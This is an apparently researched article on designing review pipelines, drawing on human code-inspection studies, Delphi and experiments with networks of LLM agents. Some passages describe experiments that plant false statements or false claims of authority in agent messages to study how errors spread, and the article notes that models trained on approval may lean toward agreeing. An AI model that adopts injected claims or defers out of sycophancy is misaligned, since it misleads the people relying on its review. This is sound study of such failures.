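Catching half of the errors halves the risk only while failures are rare, although the bounds suggest that it does so at any size. With twenty workers and p = 0.1, the unchecked result fails 88% of the time, and a hub with d = 0.5 only reduces that to 64%. To match a single worker's 10% failure rate, the hub would have to catch about 95% of errors.

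## Experiments with human reviewers

Software engineers have studied human reviewers since the 1970s, and for much of that time they have argued about one routing choice: whether reviewers should search a program for faults together or report separately.

### Inspection meetings

Fagan (1976) described IBM's inspection procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of about four people first studies the material individually, mainly to understand it. The team then meets, and a reader, usually the programmer, explains the logic aloud branch by branch while the others look for errors. A moderator from an unrelated project records each error, but the team does not try to fix it during the meeting. The material's author makes the repairs afterward, and the moderator checks that every issue is resolved. If the repairs change more than 5% of the material,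 the whole team inspects it again.

Fagan's procedure relies on the meeting to find the errors. In one insurance company's program, inspections caught 82% of all the errors found by six months after release. But Fagan didn't compare the meeting with the same people reporting separately, so the figure doesn't show how much the meeting contributed.

In *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?*, Votta (1993) measured the "meeting gain", the share of an inspection's faults that first came up in the meeting, for 20 design inspections at AT&T. The average was about 5%, which means that if an inspection produced 20 faults, reviewers had already found about 19 of them before the meeting. A later AT&T study, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), seemed to contradict this. It followed professional developers working on a commercial product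 and found an average gain of 33% across more than 100 code inspections, with many meetings at zero and some as high as 80%.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues (1995), in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, looked for an explanation in field notes and a survey of developers. Some developers searched for faults before the meeting and used it to report them. Others prepared as Fagan's teams did, reading only to get familiar with the code, and started searching in the meeting. A high meeting gain may therefore mean only that nobody had searched for faults beforehand. Where the notes were detailed enough to tell, only 30% of the gains followed a visible group discussion. Many of the rest may have come from people looking at the code a second time.

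If so, a second look alone should do as well as a meeting. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students in teams of three. Each team inspected up to two requirements documents, which had 42 and 26 known faults, in two sessions of at most two and a half hours.

| First session | Second session | Faults the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone, without recording faults | Meet and search together | 19% |
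| Search alone | Meet to collect faults and search further | 23% |
| Search alone | Search alone again | 46% |

The averages exaggerate the difference, because four of the five results for separate searching came from the document on which teams generally found more. On that document, separate searching averaged 47%, while the two meeting methods, each used by one team, found 38% and 29%. On the other document, the single team that searched separately found 42%, while the meeting methods averaged 15% and 23%. The researchers declined to draw firm conclusions from 13 results. Porter later ran the comparison with 27 professional developers, and inspections without meetings again found more. The whole advantage came from the second session, and Porter found no convincing evidence that only meetings catch certain kinds of faults.

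Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran an independent experiment with 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and didn't find significantly more defects, but they significantly reduced false findings, and the participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson put both sets of data into a common framework in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997) and found the results strikingly similar. *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles*, a thesis, reports similar results from two further experiments. Groups did better than the average individual but no better than the pooled findings of people working separately, and they filtered out false positives.

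That filtering matters more than the detection rates suggest. McCarthy and colleagues scored the teams that never met by combining their members' findings and counting only the real faults, so false alarms did not lower those teams' scores. In the AT&T code inspections, only 17% of the issues that reviewers noted in preparation were real defects that the author later repaired. The meetings dropped 31% of the reviewers' issues. Of the issues the meetings recorded, 25% were real defects, 57% concerned readability or coding standards, and 18% needed no repair. Part of the improvement from 17% to 25% came from new defects found in the meetings. The meetings were therefore a useful but incomplete filter. They could also lose real faults, though McCarthy and colleagues put that loss at only about 5% in their experiment.

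For a review pipeline, the studies support separate searching followed by a shared check of the findings, which is close to the finder-and-verifier design. They provide less support for elaborate arrangements of the search itself. Porter and colleagues also varied the number of reviewers, the number of sessions, and whether the author repaired the first session's faults before the second began. None of these changes significantly affected the detection rate, although some combinations made inspections take much longer. Delay was also a large part of the case against meetings. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a 1997 literature survey by Bruce Hungerford found that inspection meetings slowed projects by an average of two weeks because people had to coordinate their schedules.

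### Showing reviewers an existing comment

Today's code-review tools have mostly removed the wait for a meeting, but reviews are no longer separate, because reviewers can see each other's comments as soon as they are posted. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether an existing comment steers the next reviewer toward one kind of bug and away from others.

In their online experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of the same type. The bugs were either null errors, which crash the program when it uses a value that isn't there, or corner-case errors, which return a wrong result for an unusual input. About half of the developers saw a comment from a supposed earlier reviewer that correctly pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type, leaving one bug of each type to find.

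| Bug in the comment | Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null error in a parameter | Another null error | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null error in a parameter | Corner-case error | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner-case error | Another corner-case error | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner-case error | Null error | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

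Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. Developers seldom check parameters for null values because they expect the calling code to have done so, and the comment reminded them to look. The share of reviewers who found the bug rose about fivefold. Spadini and colleagues write that the comment made a reviewer 12 times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio.

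The researchers found no evidence that the comment lowered detection of the other bug type, and they see no reason to hide comments from later reviewers. That is a fair reading of the significance tests, but the experiment was too small to rule out harm. Detection of the other type was lower in both changes, by 15 and 5 percentage points. For the larger drop, the 95% confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.09 to 2.00, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe drop in the odds of detection to a doubling. The researchers argue that the effect would be negligible in size even with ten times as many participants and the same proportions, but missing 15 more bugs in every hundred would probably matter to a team.

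The comment was also always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the earlier reviewer reports a false problem or writes that everything looks fine, which are the cases that matter for echo effects and rubber-stamping. Spadini and colleagues cite Thongtanunam and Hassan's observational work on verdicts for tens of thousands of changes in two open-source projects. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers was associated with how defect-prone a change was, though other factors had stronger associations. We can't tell from such records whether one reviewer influenced another or both reacted to the same code.

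### Seeing other people's estimates

Experiments on numerical estimates isolate influence more cleanly, since each person can answer before and after seeing others' answers. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students, in groups of 12, to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics. Students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or every individual estimate.

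Seeing one another's estimates narrowed the spread of the students' answers without significantly improving their collective estimate. The true value tended to end up near the edge of the range of answers or outside it, so the range would have misled an observer who used it as a guide. The students also became more confident as they converged. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes a similar danger, in which estimates cluster more tightly around a biased value and the cluster looks like agreement.

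Farrell (2011) objected in a published letter that the same data show individuals getting better. Both descriptions can be true, because for any set of estimates

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of the estimates

Suppose three reviewers estimate how many customers a bug will affect, and the true number is 100. They say 60, 100 and 170. Their mean is 110, with a squared error of 100, while the average individual squared error is about 2,167. Each then sees the mean and moves halfway toward it, to 85, 105 and 140. The average individual squared error falls to about 617, but the mean stays at 110. If they continue until all three say 110, the individual error is at its lowest, but someone reading their reports has no reason to think the answer might be 100. Lorenz and colleagues made essentially this point when they replied to Farrell that individual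 improvement can go along with collective tunnel vision.

Later experiments support what Farrell says about individuals. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds while seeing one another's answers. The median individual error on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, so nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange.

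Influence can also improve the group's mean if more accurate people revise less. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. In networks built around one central person, the outcome depended on whether that person's estimate pulled the group toward the truth, much as in DeGroot's averaging model. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes part of the conflict between studies to how the first-round answers were distributed. So Lorenz and colleagues established that agreement after an exchange is weak evidence of accuracy, but not that exchanging estimates generally makes a group less accurate.

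A pipeline that needs one good final answer may gain from an exchange between reviewers, but one that uses disagreement as a warning should record each reviewer's first answer before reviewers see one another's. Keeping both the first and revised answers also shows how far each reviewer moved. The paper on resistance to social influence proposes using these individual differences, and *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* notes evidence that selecting the people who resist influence improved collective accuracy. The same paper cites a finding that seeing others' confidence led people to change their predictions for the worse, which is a reason for caution in any design that passes confidence scores between reviewers.

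### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the benefit of exchanging views while limiting the pressure to conform. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, and a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, such as the median and the spread, sometimes with the reasons experts gave. Each expert may then revise their answers, and after a few rounds the coordinator takes the median as the group's answer. In routing terms, this is blind review followed by an aggregator that sends its output back to the reviewers, who never communicate directly.

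Dalkey and Helmer (1963) reported an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, the largest estimate was about twice the smallest. The trial showed that the estimates converged, but it could not show whether they were accurate because the right answer was unknown.

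*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the Delphi studies that measured accuracy. Delphi groups beat a simple pooling of first answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. These counts don't measure how large the gains were.

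The content of the coordinator's feedback also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some forecasters only the group's median and others the anonymous reasons behind the forecasts. Those who received reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to be improvements. This fits cascade theory, which distinguishes passing on a verdict from passing on the evidence for it.

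### Effects that could carry over to language models

People follow others for two broad reasons, which *A normative theory of luck* calls informational and normative. They may believe that the others know something, or they may feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. The informational reason has a direct counterpart in a language-model reviewer that reads an earlier verdict. The arithmetic of converging estimates applies to any group, human or not, that averages its members' estimates.

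Discomfort, status and career concerns are specific to human reviewers. Fagan insisted that managers never use inspection results to appraise programmers. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links conformity to what people stand to gain, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that links hostile review comments to stress and burnout. A model has no career to protect, but training on human approval may incline it to agree, which would look the same as human conformity in the review record. Removing names, as Delphi does, might achieve less with models than with people, since a majority could create pressure to agree even without names.

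The findings about fatigue and scheduling don't apply to agents either. Fagan limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. Models can lose accuracy on long inputs, but a shorter input might help and a break wouldn't. Agents can exchange findings in seconds, which removes the two-week delay that counted against meetings, so the choice between the designs depends on accuracy and how much computing each design needs.

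The two results most useful to a pipeline designer are also the hardest to apply to models. A person who searches a document again remembers the first attempt and may have rested in between. A model that reads the same input in a new session differs from its first run only through random variation in its output, so a second pass may find much less that is new. The reminder effect depended on Java developers' habit of trusting the calling code. A comment about null values would add little for a model that already checks for them, so a designer would first have to find out which kinds of bug that model tends to skip.

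## Experiments on who hears whom

Language-model agents are easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can rerun the same agents on the same questions and change only which agents read which answers. Meng and colleagues ran such an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer after reading messages from other agents. In a full network, every agent read messages from all the others. In a ring, each agent read messages from one neighbour, and in a star, a central agent exchanged messages with the rest.

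| Network | Accuracy with three agents | Accuracy with five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 73.25% | 51.58% |
| Star | 69.00% | 57.00% |
| Ring | 67.17% | 58.33% |

The full network did best with three agents and worst with five.

### Adding agents that share a mistake

The paper doesn't name the task behind these scores. The experiment reported alongside them uses Correlated-Trap, a synthetic task in which one agent receives evidence for the right answer and all the others receive the same misleading passage. If the network comparison used it too, the reversal has a simple explanation. Going from three agents to five raises the number of misled agents from two to four. In a full network, each misled agent then reads one good message and three bad ones instead of one of each, and the well-informed agent reads four bad messages instead of two. On a ring, each agent still reads only one message,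 but the good evidence reaches one misled agent in four instead of one in two, which may be why the ring's accuracy also fell.

The Correlated-Trap experiment used Gemma-3-4B, another small open model, and counted corrections and new errors separately. With three agents and one exchange of messages, 17.83% of wrong answers became right and 1.50% of right answers became wrong. After a second exchange, these figures had risen to 43.50% and 21.50%. At these rates, one exchange raises overall accuracy if more than about 8% of answers start out wrong, and a second raises it further only if more than about 44% do. One exchange among five agents corrected only 7.50% of wrong answers.

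### What a single message changes

Group scores don't show which messages helped or hurt. To find out, Meng and colleagues used their rerun test, which repeats a run with one message deleted or scrambled. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, 5.70% of the messages sent to Qwen3-4B turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.20% did the reverse. The great majority did not change whether the answer was right.

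The researchers then looked for the effect inside the receiver. They left the message out but copied in some of the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, from the run that included it. On the Wikipedia questions, this reproduced about 97% of the changed answers in both models tested. On Correlated-Trap, it reproduced only 1% to 16%, depending on the model, so the method explains least on the task built to produce shared errors. Rerunning the receiver without the message doesn't depend on this step, so a team that logs its agents' inputs could delete one reviewer's comment from another's context, run the review several times with and without it, and compare the verdicts.

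The facts and reasoning in a message influenced the agent more than the suggested answer did. On Correlated-Trap, Gemma-3-4B reached 89.65% accuracy after reading a full message, 90.14% after reading only its facts and reasoning, and 52.22% after reading only its suggested answer. Facts and reasoning could also lead a correct agent to change its answer, while a suggested answer alone did not. The standard cascade model, in which agents see only one another's verdicts, therefore omits most of what influenced Gemma-3-4B.

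The researchers also tested repetition by sending the receiver seven messages that were identical copies, rewordings of one message, or separate pieces of evidence. When the messages supported the right answer, all three versions corrected more than 99% of wrong answers. When they supported the shared error, identical copies misled 6.25% of correct receivers, rewordings misled 73.19%, and separate evidence misled 95.14%. Several reviewers who describe one false bug in their own words would produce such rewordings, which is a reason to merge duplicates before other reviewers read them.

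Meng and colleagues also built a selector that decides which messages to deliver. With two senders it works as follows:

1. Both senders write their messages.
2. The receiver reads each possible combination (neither message, either one alone, or both), and the system records its activations before it answers.
3. A scoring formula combines the change in the receiver's activations with information about the senders. The option of delivering nothing always scores zero.
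4. The receiver answers using the combination with the highest score.

The researchers fitted the formula on 340 questions with known answers, so they could check whether each combination had helped. On new questions, Qwen3-4B answered 78.75% correctly with no messages, 83.89% with both and 91.11% with the selected ones. Compared with delivering both messages, selection corrected 65 answers and made 13 wrong. The other two models gained less, 4 to 5 percentage points over delivering both.

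In one example, two agents gave wrong answers to a problem about bees leaving a hive. One forgot to subtract the bees that had already returned, and the other left out the later departures. A third agent got the right answer after reading both messages, but not after reading either one alone. A filter that discards every message with a wrong conclusion would have removed both. However, the selector needs access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide, and the number of combinations doubles with each sender, reaching 1,024 with ten.

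### Hubs and dense networks

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested networks of seven agents that judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. In the star network, six agents reported to a hub, which decided in one round. The other networks had no hub, and their agents exchanged judgements with two to six neighbours until they all agreed or ten rounds had passed.

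A formula combined the judgements. Each agent i gives a label yᵢ (0 for true, 1 for false), a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1, and a short reason. Its new score is

sᵢ = [α pᵢ yᵢ + (1 − α) Σⱼ pⱼ yⱼ] / [α pᵢ + (1 − α) Σⱼ pⱼ]

where the sums run over its neighbours and α sets how heavily it weighs its own view. The agent's label becomes "false" if the score is at least 0.5. An α of 0.75 usually gave the best accuracy. For GPT-4o, which got 70% right on its own, the results at that setting were:

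| Network | Accuracy | Average rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 82% | 1 (the hub decides) |
| Two neighbours | 79% | 5.1 |
| Three neighbours | 82% | 4.7 |
| Four neighbours | 83% | 4.1 |
| Five neighbours | 84% | 3.5 |
| Six neighbours (full network) | 85% | 3.4 |

Agents in denser networks agreed sooner and scored slightly higher. The accuracy differences may be noise, since the paper reports only that standard errors were below 0.09, or nine percentage points. The effect of a given α also depends on how many neighbours an agent has. If all agents are equally confident, an agent with two neighbours gives its own view 60% of the weight, so it never switches under the formula. An agent with six neighbours gives its own view a third of the weight and switches when five of the six disagree.

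Agents also read their neighbours' reasons before stating a view, so neighbours can influence them outside the formula. At α = 1 the formula gives neighbours no weight, yet fully connected GPT-4o groups, presumably persuaded by the written reasons, reached agreement fastest at that setting, in 2.9 rounds.

When GPT-4o groups were wrong, denser connections and a lower α led to more high-confidence errors. A full network can thus be more accurate on average but give less warning when it fails. A star has a different weakness: the hub's answer is the group's answer, and the other agents can't outvote it. Han and colleagues tested this with two branches of agents reporting to the hub, one using the hub's model and the other a different model. A GPT-4o hub got 82% right when the other branch used GPT-3.5. A GPT-3.5 hub got 77% right when the other branch used GPT-4o, which was no better than the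 GPT-4o agents reporting to it.

The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with other GPT-3.5 agents 81% of the time and with the more accurate GPT-4o agents 69% of the time. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that hubs are more receptive to reasoning like their own. But two copies of one model would tend to agree even without reading each other's answers, and Han and colleagues did not rerun the experiment without messages to separate the two explanations. Either explanation is a reason for caution when an aggregator uses the same model as some of its reviewers.

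### Error amplification under a fixed budget

Adding agents usually adds computation, so a group may outperform a single agent simply because it used more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and architecture with the same prompts and tools and a matched token budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one). They gave single agents more steps to compensate for the lack of other agents. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

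The independent architecture had three agents that never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized architecture, three workers reported to an orchestrator. The hybrid added some direct messages between workers to this design. In the decentralized architecture, three agents debated, and each could see every message.

Two figures from this paper are widely quoted: independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. These are trace-level estimates, not failure rates. Kim and colleagues describe them as the extra work caused by coordination failures, inferred from the tokens in the agents' logs. In a version revised in 2026, they distinguish these estimates from a task-level ratio, a group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they report as about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column below applies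 the task-level definition to the paper's average success rates.

| Architecture | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

So independent agents failed about 18% more often than one agent, not 17 times as often. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret as a measure of coordination trouble, because it is highest for the independent agents, which exchange no messages and have no coordination failures under the paper's own error categories. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the architectures, the factor had no significant direct effect on performance (p = 0.66).

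The independent result is also weak evidence about blind review, since nothing in that architecture compared or checked the agents' outputs. The control for token budget may be imperfect too. Centralized groups solved about as many tasks as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with equal token use.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations separately, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and the centralized group 63.1%. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, every group did worse than the single agent, which scored 56.8%, and the independent group scored only 17.0%. On software repair, the single agent solved 52.2% of tasks and the groups between 44.4% and 51.1%. Each software result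 is based on only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The agents in the software tests were also sharing the repair work, not reviewing a finished change.

Kim and colleagues present as their most robust finding that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Their statistics support this less firmly than the paper suggests. The finding depends on an interaction in their model between single-agent success and number of agents, which is no longer significant when they account for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant shows only that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The 45% rule did fit 94% of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark for software repair and command-line tasks.

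The study also suggests that strong workers matter more than a strong hub on some tasks. It compared three pairs of centralized teams on web research. In each pair, one team had a strong orchestrator and weak workers, and the other had the reverse. The team with strong workers scored two to five percentage points higher in every pair, probably because the workers had to find the evidence and an orchestrator can't judge a page that nobody retrieved. By contrast, Han and colleagues gave every agent the same background on the claim, so the hub could reach its own verdict. A pipeline whose reviewers search different parts of a codebase is more like the web-research teams, which is a reason to give the reviewers stronger models before upgrading the aggregator.

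### How one early error spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how a single error spread from agent to agent. They planted a false statement, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it, excluding those that explicitly rejected it. In five of six widely used agent frameworks, every agent used the false statement, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

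The shape of the network determined the timing. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it jumped to all the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in frameworks where agents broadcast their messages, it reached nearly everyone within three message steps. Xie and colleagues model this like an infection. If an agent reads k others that hold the error, and each has a chance β of passing it on, the agent adopts it with probability

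1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For the broadcast network, the best fit was β = 0.37. At that value, a reader adopts the error 37% of the time when one agent it reads carries the error, and 75% of the time when three do. The fitted chance that an agent dropped the error in a given round was at most 2.5% in any network.

The paper derives an early-warning rule from this model. An error tends to grow if βρ is larger than the recovery rate, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly a network feeds messages back into itself. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a full network, 2 in a star, 1 in a one-way ring and 0 in a one-way chain. A pipeline with a low ρ can still be unsafe, since a one-way chain can carry an error to its last member.

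How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two star frameworks, an error planted in the hub reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached 15.9% of them in one framework and 9.7% in the other. The hub therefore limited the spread of workers' errors.

These spread rates probably exceed those of ordinary mistakes. Developers train models to follow their instructions, so a false statement in those instructions has more authority than another agent's mistake. When the researchers put a plainly stated false claim in an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final product, except in one framework on calculation problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the message falsely suggested authority or urgency, the claim reached the final product in at least 76.7% of runs in every framework but one. The tone of a finding is therefore itself a risk in a review pipeline,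 and an aggregator could reduce that risk by passing on the evidence without the emphasis.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time because later work builds on them. As evidence, they report that corrections at steps 2, 4 and 6 came after 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. But this measure rises almost automatically when the correction comes later. It shows how much work an error has affected, not whether the agents resist the correction.

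Their remedy tracks the origin of each claim. A program sits between the agents and handles every message before delivery:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from the record go through. Those that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite.
4. For claims that are neither, a setting decides whether to check all of them, check only those from influential agents, or pass them on with a label saying that they are unverified.

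| Defence | Final product free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| A filter judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim tracking, unverified claims passed on with a label | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, every uncertain claim checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The filter that judged whole messages stopped most errors but usually stopped the work too. Claim tracking could remove one sentence and let the rest of the message through. Most of its benefit came from blocking. When the researchers kept detection on but turned blocking off, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so a team without a comparable reference should expect less benefit. In code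 review, a test suite could provide part of that reference.

### Reassigning critics between rounds

All these networks stay fixed while the agents work. In Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, a router chooses a new network before every round of debate. It uses fixed scoring rules and needs no training. Each agent first gives an answer, its reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 5. The router then considers many ways of assigning agents to positions in a sparse network, where every agent receives the same small number of critiques. It scores each assignment as

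score = a × T − b × I − c × L

where a, b and c are fixed weights. T is the share of links that run from a confident agent to an unsure one with a different answer. I rises when agents that have already persuaded others get many targets, and L rises when unsure agents act as critics. The router picks at random among the assignments, strongly favouring those with high scores.

Each critic reads its target's answer and reasoning and writes a critique. The target revises its answer and marks every critique as accepted or rejected. The router updates each critic's influence score as

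new influence = β × old influence + (1 − β) × share of its critiques accepted

where β now sets how slowly the score changes. With β = 0.5, a critic that starts at zero and has all its critiques accepted moves to 0.5. In the next round, the router tends to give that critic fewer targets. After the last round, the agents vote.

Feng and colleagues reduce the reach of a persuasive critic because acceptance shows that a critique was convincing, not that it was correct, and a convincing agent that is wrong could mislead the whole group. However, a critic that is persuasive because it is right also loses reach. A pipeline with a ground-truth check could avoid this by counting only the critiques that a test confirms. The influence rule also needs some positions to have more targets than others. If every agent criticised the same number of other agents, the value of I would be equal for all assignments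 and accepted critiques would change nothing.

PEAR beat the strongest competing debate method by up to 9.0 percentage points in tests with six models on four benchmarks of knowledge, factual accuracy and mathematics. The paper proves that its router treats agents alike whatever their labels, but also that this symmetry does not change expected accuracy when the agents are interchangeable, so the gain must come from matching critics to targets. Unlike Meng and colleagues' selector, PEAR does not need access to activations, so it works with closed models. But it has to choose critics before any agent has written a critique, so it relies on the agents' stated confidence.

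### Speaking order and anchoring

A reviewer anchors on an earlier verdict if reading it pulls the reviewer's own judgement toward it. Feng and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that agents in dominant positions disproportionately affected the outcome of debates. They also cite Tian and colleagues (2026), who found that errors left in the record of earlier rounds can keep misleading agents. PEAR's changing assignments are a response to both problems.

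Position is not quite the same as order, though, since a hub has influence because many agents read it, and an early speaker because the others haven't yet formed a view. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested order directly by running the same agents in opposite orders. A team could do this on changes containing known bugs, by running reviewers A then B, then B then A, and comparing both results with blind reviews.

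The message experiments suggest that, if Gemma-3-4B is typical, the word "approved" would have little effect on a later reviewer, while a plausible explanation of why the code is safe could have a large one. An early reviewer's reasoning would then be both the most useful thing to pass on and the most dangerous. Xie and colleagues found that a false claim of authority can also have a strong effect, so a verdict attributed to a lead reviewer may carry more weight than the same verdict without the title.

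### What fixed-answer tasks can show about review

Most of these experiments use questions with one right answer, often with only two options. This makes influence easy to measure, because the researcher knows when a message has turned a right answer into a wrong one and can repeat the test hundreds of times. Approving or rejecting a change is also a choice between two options, so the results apply most directly to gates.

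Results from two-option questions transfer less well to the search for bugs. When a question has only two options, any two agents that are wrong must give the same answer. Two reviewers who raise false alarms about a program will often name different problems, which gives an aggregator a reason to doubt both. Two-option tasks can therefore make false consensus look more common than it would be among written findings. The comparison is closer for missed bugs, because reviewers who overlook different bugs all return the same empty report.

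Giving a model the possible answers also makes the task easier. Gemma-3-4B, working alone, chose the correct one of two answers to the Wikipedia questions 78.75% of the time. When it had to write the answer itself, on other questions from the same collection, it scored 24.72%. A reviewer's task is more like the second, since it isn't given a list that contains the real bug.

The choice of models limits the results too. Meng and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues chose older models so that their training would predate the fact-checks. Stronger models may resist misleading messages better, or write more persuasive ones.

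Kim and colleagues add that single-question tests can make groups look better than they are. A vote can cancel separate mistakes on one question, but in a long task an early mistake changes what every later agent works with. Fixed-answer tasks also leave out much of the work of a review. In these tasks, an agent that accepts a correction only has to switch to the right answer, while an author agent that accepts a finding about a double charge still has to write code that prevents it.

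## Experiments on whether criticism changes the work

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang and colleagues recorded what came between each warning and the next answer to see how often an author agent acts on correct criticism. They used 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b served as every agent and as the evaluator that compared submitted answers with the answer key.

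They compared four designs:

1. One agent answers once.
2. One agent has up to three attempts and gets a hint after each failure.
3. A planner breaks the problem down, an executor (the author agent) writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it for submission or sends it back. The team has up to three attempts, each with two rounds of internal review. The paper calls this design PER, after the three roles.
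4. In broadcast, three peers discuss the problem and must all approve a shared draft before submitting it. They also have up to three attempts.

| Design | Solved at first submission | Solved in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| PER | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
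| Broadcast | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

Both teams solved more problems than the single agent with retries, but PER used about 8 times as many tokens and broadcast about 13 times as many. The gain came almost entirely from hard problems. On the two easiest of Omni-MATH's ten difficulty tiers, the teams led by at most about two percentage points. On tiers 6 to 9, PER led by 10 to 16 points and broadcast by 14 to 20.

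### Detection, uptake and repair

The records of each review show where the two teams differed.

| Measure | PER | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that drew a warning (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct warnings after which the next answer changed (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct warnings after which the answer became right (repair) | 5.1% | 28.6% |
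| False warnings after which a right answer stayed right | 92.1% | 70.8% |

PER's reviewer raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. It gave 5,253 correct warnings, and the next answer did not change after about two thirds of them. In one case, the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the team submitted the old one.

Uptake here includes switches from one wrong answer to another. If the uptake and repair rates cover roughly the same cases, about 15% of the changed answers in PER were right, compared with 31% in broadcast. Answers also changed more often in broadcast.

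Part of the uptake gap follows from the rules, because PER's executor can return the same answer but broadcast can't submit a draft until every peer approves it. The 93.5% figure therefore shows only that broadcast's procedure made criticism hard to ignore, not that its members found it more convincing.

### What uptake leaves unexplained

Broadcast's discussion before the first draft may have contributed as much to its higher score as its handling of criticism did. Broadcast acted on criticism much more often than PER, but its net gain from internal review (wrong answers repaired minus right answers spoiled) was only slightly larger, at 6.7 percentage points compared with 5.8. It repaired a larger share of its wrong answers, but it had fewer to repair and spoiled more right ones. The reported rates imply that about 41% of broadcast's answers were wrong before review, compared with 64% of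 PER's. Both figures include repeated attempts at problems a team had already failed, so they overstate how often the first drafts were wrong.

The two teams also differed in their prompts, their memory of earlier attempts, the number of discussion rounds and the rule for submitting. Broadcast used 54% more tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a comparison of complete designs, not of routing alone.

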